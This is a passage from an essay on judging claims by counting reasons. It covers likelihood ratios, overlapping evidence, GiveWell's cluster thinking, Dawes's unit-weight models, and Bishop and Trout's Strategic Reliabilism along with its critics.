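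A list of reasons also doesn't show how they combine. Suppose a plan works only if five independent steps all succeed, and each has a 90 per cent chance of success. The plan then has a 59 per cent chance of working. If new evidence cuts one step's chance to 10 per cent, the plan's chance drops to about 7 per cent, but on a list this evidence counts as only one point against the plan. If any one of the five steps were enough for the plan to work, the same evidence would hardly matter.

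Sinick accepted that biased exposure and shared sources were serious problems, and recommended using both approaches together. He also advised collecting arguments from people who disagree. On the log-odds scale only the total matters, so there is no general reason to prefer many weak arguments to one strong one, or the reverse. One argument with a likelihood ratio of 20 outweighs seven independent ones with a ratio of 1.5 each. The disagreement is therefore about whether people more often overrate a strong argument or treat overlapping weak ones as independent. Sinick drew on his own experience, and neither he nor his critics had measured which mistake is more common.

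GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), which acknowledges Sinick's idea, recommends a related approach for choosing between charities. Sequence thinking means putting every consideration into one model and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives and limiting the weight of uncertain ones. Under cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an argument that it is ten times as promising.

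GiveWell's method of rating charities resembled an improper linear model. It scored them on several criteria, on something close to a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and preferred those that did well on more than one. Because the scale is bounded, a single bad estimate has a limited effect on the result. The effect can be much larger when someone multiplies the probabilities in a chain of ten propositions. If each is given 50 to 80 per cent but one deserves one in 100,000, the result is far too high.

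For a claim that is either true or false, Bayes' rule can justify such a limit. If one false claim in 20 would have an equally impressive argument for it, finding that argument can't multiply the odds by more than 20, whatever numbers the argument contains. A limit on how much *value* can count is harder to defend, because a small chance of an enormous benefit may be worth a great deal. GiveWell's evidence is mainly that good forecasting systems combine several models. This supports using several perspectives, but it is weaker evidence about how strictly to limit each one.

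### One reason written as three

Unlike a GRE score, a reason has no natural boundaries. Suppose someone thinks a firm is equally likely to fail soon or to survive. The firm has missed a payment to a supplier, which is four times as probable if it is failing as if it is not. It is also hiring, which is half as probable if it is failing, and has won a contract, which is 0.4 times as probable. The count of reasons is 2 to 1 against failure. If the three facts are independent, the odds of failure are 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, a probability of 44 per cent.

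Now suppose someone lists the missed payment as three items: the firm didn't pay on time, the supplier's invoice is overdue, and the firm owes the supplier money. The count becomes 3 to 2 in favour of failure. But the two extra statements, like Wittgenstein's second copy of the newspaper, add no new information, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of failure stays at 44 per cent.

However a report is divided, the likelihood ratios of its parts multiply to the ratio for the whole, because each part's ratio takes the earlier parts into account. If a report has a ratio of 4 and each of its three parts adds some information, their ratios might be 2, 1.6 and 1.25.

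To decide whether to merge two items, a person can imagine already knowing whether the claim is true. If learning one item would still make the other much more likely, the two overlap. Anyone who knows that the firm missed the payment, for example, already knows that the invoice is overdue.

### Putting numbers on the list

Writing a weight beside each reason makes a disagreement easier to find. Two people may accept the same five reasons and reach opposite conclusions because one of them cares much more about cost. If both write down their weights, they can see that difference and discuss it. The weights also keep a reader from assuming that the writer considers a minor point important.

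The online discussion *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* concerns the idea that listeners average arguments instead of adding them up. One participant guessed that listeners judge a case by its weakest argument, or by its strongest if they like the speaker. These are impressions rather than experimental results, but averaging would fit what Mislavsky and Gaertig found for numerical forecasts. If listeners do average, adding a sound but weak reason could make a case less convincing.

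A scale from 1 to 5 is easy to use but can't show that one reason matters a hundred times as much as another. For a factual claim, the writer can instead give a starting probability and update it after each reason. If the probability goes from 50 per cent to 60, then to 75, then back to 60, the second reason doubled the odds and the third halved them. Updating also encourages the writer to ask what each reason adds to the earlier ones, which helps avoid counting the same evidence twice.

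There is less evidence that intuitive weights make the conclusion more accurate. In all five rows of Dawes's table, unit weights predicted better than weights derived from the judges' own ratings. A sensible compromise is to start with equal weights and change them only where one reason is clearly stronger than another. Readers can still challenge the weights, and the writer doesn't have to invent fine distinctions.

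### An epistemology built on simple rules

In their 2005 book, the philosophers Bishop and Trout based a general theory of good reasoning on the success of simple prediction rules. They objected that most English-speaking epistemologists test theories of knowledge against their own considered judgments about examples. They argued that a physicist who worked that way would have rejected relativity because it contradicts people's judgments about which events are simultaneous. They wanted to start instead from psychological research on which ways of reasoning work.

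In their theory, *Strategic Reliabilism*, they judge a way of reasoning by how reliable it is across a wide range of problems, how much effort it takes, and how much the problems matter. On this view, a slightly less accurate method can be better if it saves effort for other important problems. A count that is right 84 per cent of the time may therefore be preferable to a Bayesian calculation that is right 85 per cent of the time but takes hours.

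In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, the second chapter of their book, Bishop and Trout compare a linear model to a jury in which each juror considers one piece of evidence. If every juror is right more often than not, and they judge independently, a simple majority is likely to be right, and almost certain to be if the jury is large enough. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why models with only two or three cues do so well. They also say that weights matter little when the problem is hard, the cues are reasonably predictive, and the cues partly overlap. For someone counting reasons, overlap makes the weights less important but also means that each extra reason adds less.

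In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgement* (2006), a review of Bishop and Trout's book, Stich asks how experimental results can show how people *ought* to reason. Bishop and Trout rely on the principle that poor reasoning tends to lead to worse outcomes in the long run, which they call an empirical claim. To test it, we would need a way to recognise good reasoning without relying on its outcomes. We can't use intuition for this, because many of the rules they recommend are deeply counterintuitive.

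Stich also points out that accurate beliefs don't always lead to the best outcomes. He cites research by Shelley Taylor and colleagues in which unrealistically optimistic HIV patients coped better and had slower disease progression. These are serious problems for a general theory of good reasoning. They matter less to a hospital choosing a diagnostic rule, because the hospital already knows it wants accurate diagnoses.

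A reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* criticised how Bishop and Trout use their evidence. Bishop and Trout say that one of psychology's most robust findings is that unstructured interviews make predictions worse, and they cite four studies. The reviewer found that one had mixed results and two concerned only medical schools, and couldn't trace the fourth because the citation was wrong. The reviewer also denied that importance has anything to do with good reasoning, since David Hume's argument against the immortality of the soul can depress its readers without being any worse as an argument.

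In a 2005 review of Bishop and Trout, Neil Levy objected that tested prediction rules exist only for a few specialised, recurring problems, so most people can't use them most of the time. This is the objection that matters most for everyday argument. Levy also thought traditional epistemology was less conservative than Bishop and Trout claimed, because a philosopher can give up an intuition when there is better reason to accept the theory. Bishop and Trout offer general advice for problems without a tested rule, but a parole rule's success doesn't show that counting reasons works for a new question.

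### Making a count safer

The simplest precaution is to fix the list before looking at the evidence. Sinick suggested asking what the world would be like if the claim were true, writing down four to eight independent predictions, and then checking them, so that failures count as well as successes. Suppose each prediction comes true 70 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 40 per cent if it is false. Starting from even odds, five successes out of six raise the probability of the claim to 89 per cent, while three out of six lower it to 40 per cent.

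Dawes's results show that fixed lists can work, but he didn't compare them with lists that people extend as they argue. The interview studies come closer to that comparison, because the interviewers gathered extra impressions without a fixed plan. But the problems the Notre Dame reviewer found make the studies weaker evidence than Bishop and Trout suggest.

Merging overlapping items and starting from a base rate both follow from probability theory. When the base rate is low, someone counting reasons needs a larger margin in favour. Bishop and Trout cite no test of whether either step makes people's counts more accurate. Students tested by Juslin and colleagues handled base rates better when they could add log-odds, but the experimenters had told them how strong the evidence was. Someone could test merging by asking forecasters to list reasons for a few hundred questions, having half the forecasters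 combine overlapping items, and comparing both groups' counts with the outcomes.

The most direct evidence concerns the precaution of setting aside decisive items, such as Meehl's broken leg, and it is discouraging. Bishop and Trout cite several studies in which people could override a formula, sometimes after learning that it was more reliable than experts. These people saw too many exceptions and predicted less accurately than the formula alone. Expertise usually made no difference, although experts could sometimes improve on a formula when they had a well-tested theory of the subject.

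So anyone who sets items aside needs a strict standard for what counts as decisive. A psychologist who had developed a rule for predicting whether people convicted of child sexual abuse would reoffend told Bishop and Trout that the rule always needs correcting if it gives a dead person any chance of reoffending, but few exceptions are that clear. The Notre Dame reviewer noted that people can choose a standard between never overriding a rule and overriding it whenever they think they know better. A person counting reasons could write down in advance which facts would settle the question, and leave everything else in the count.
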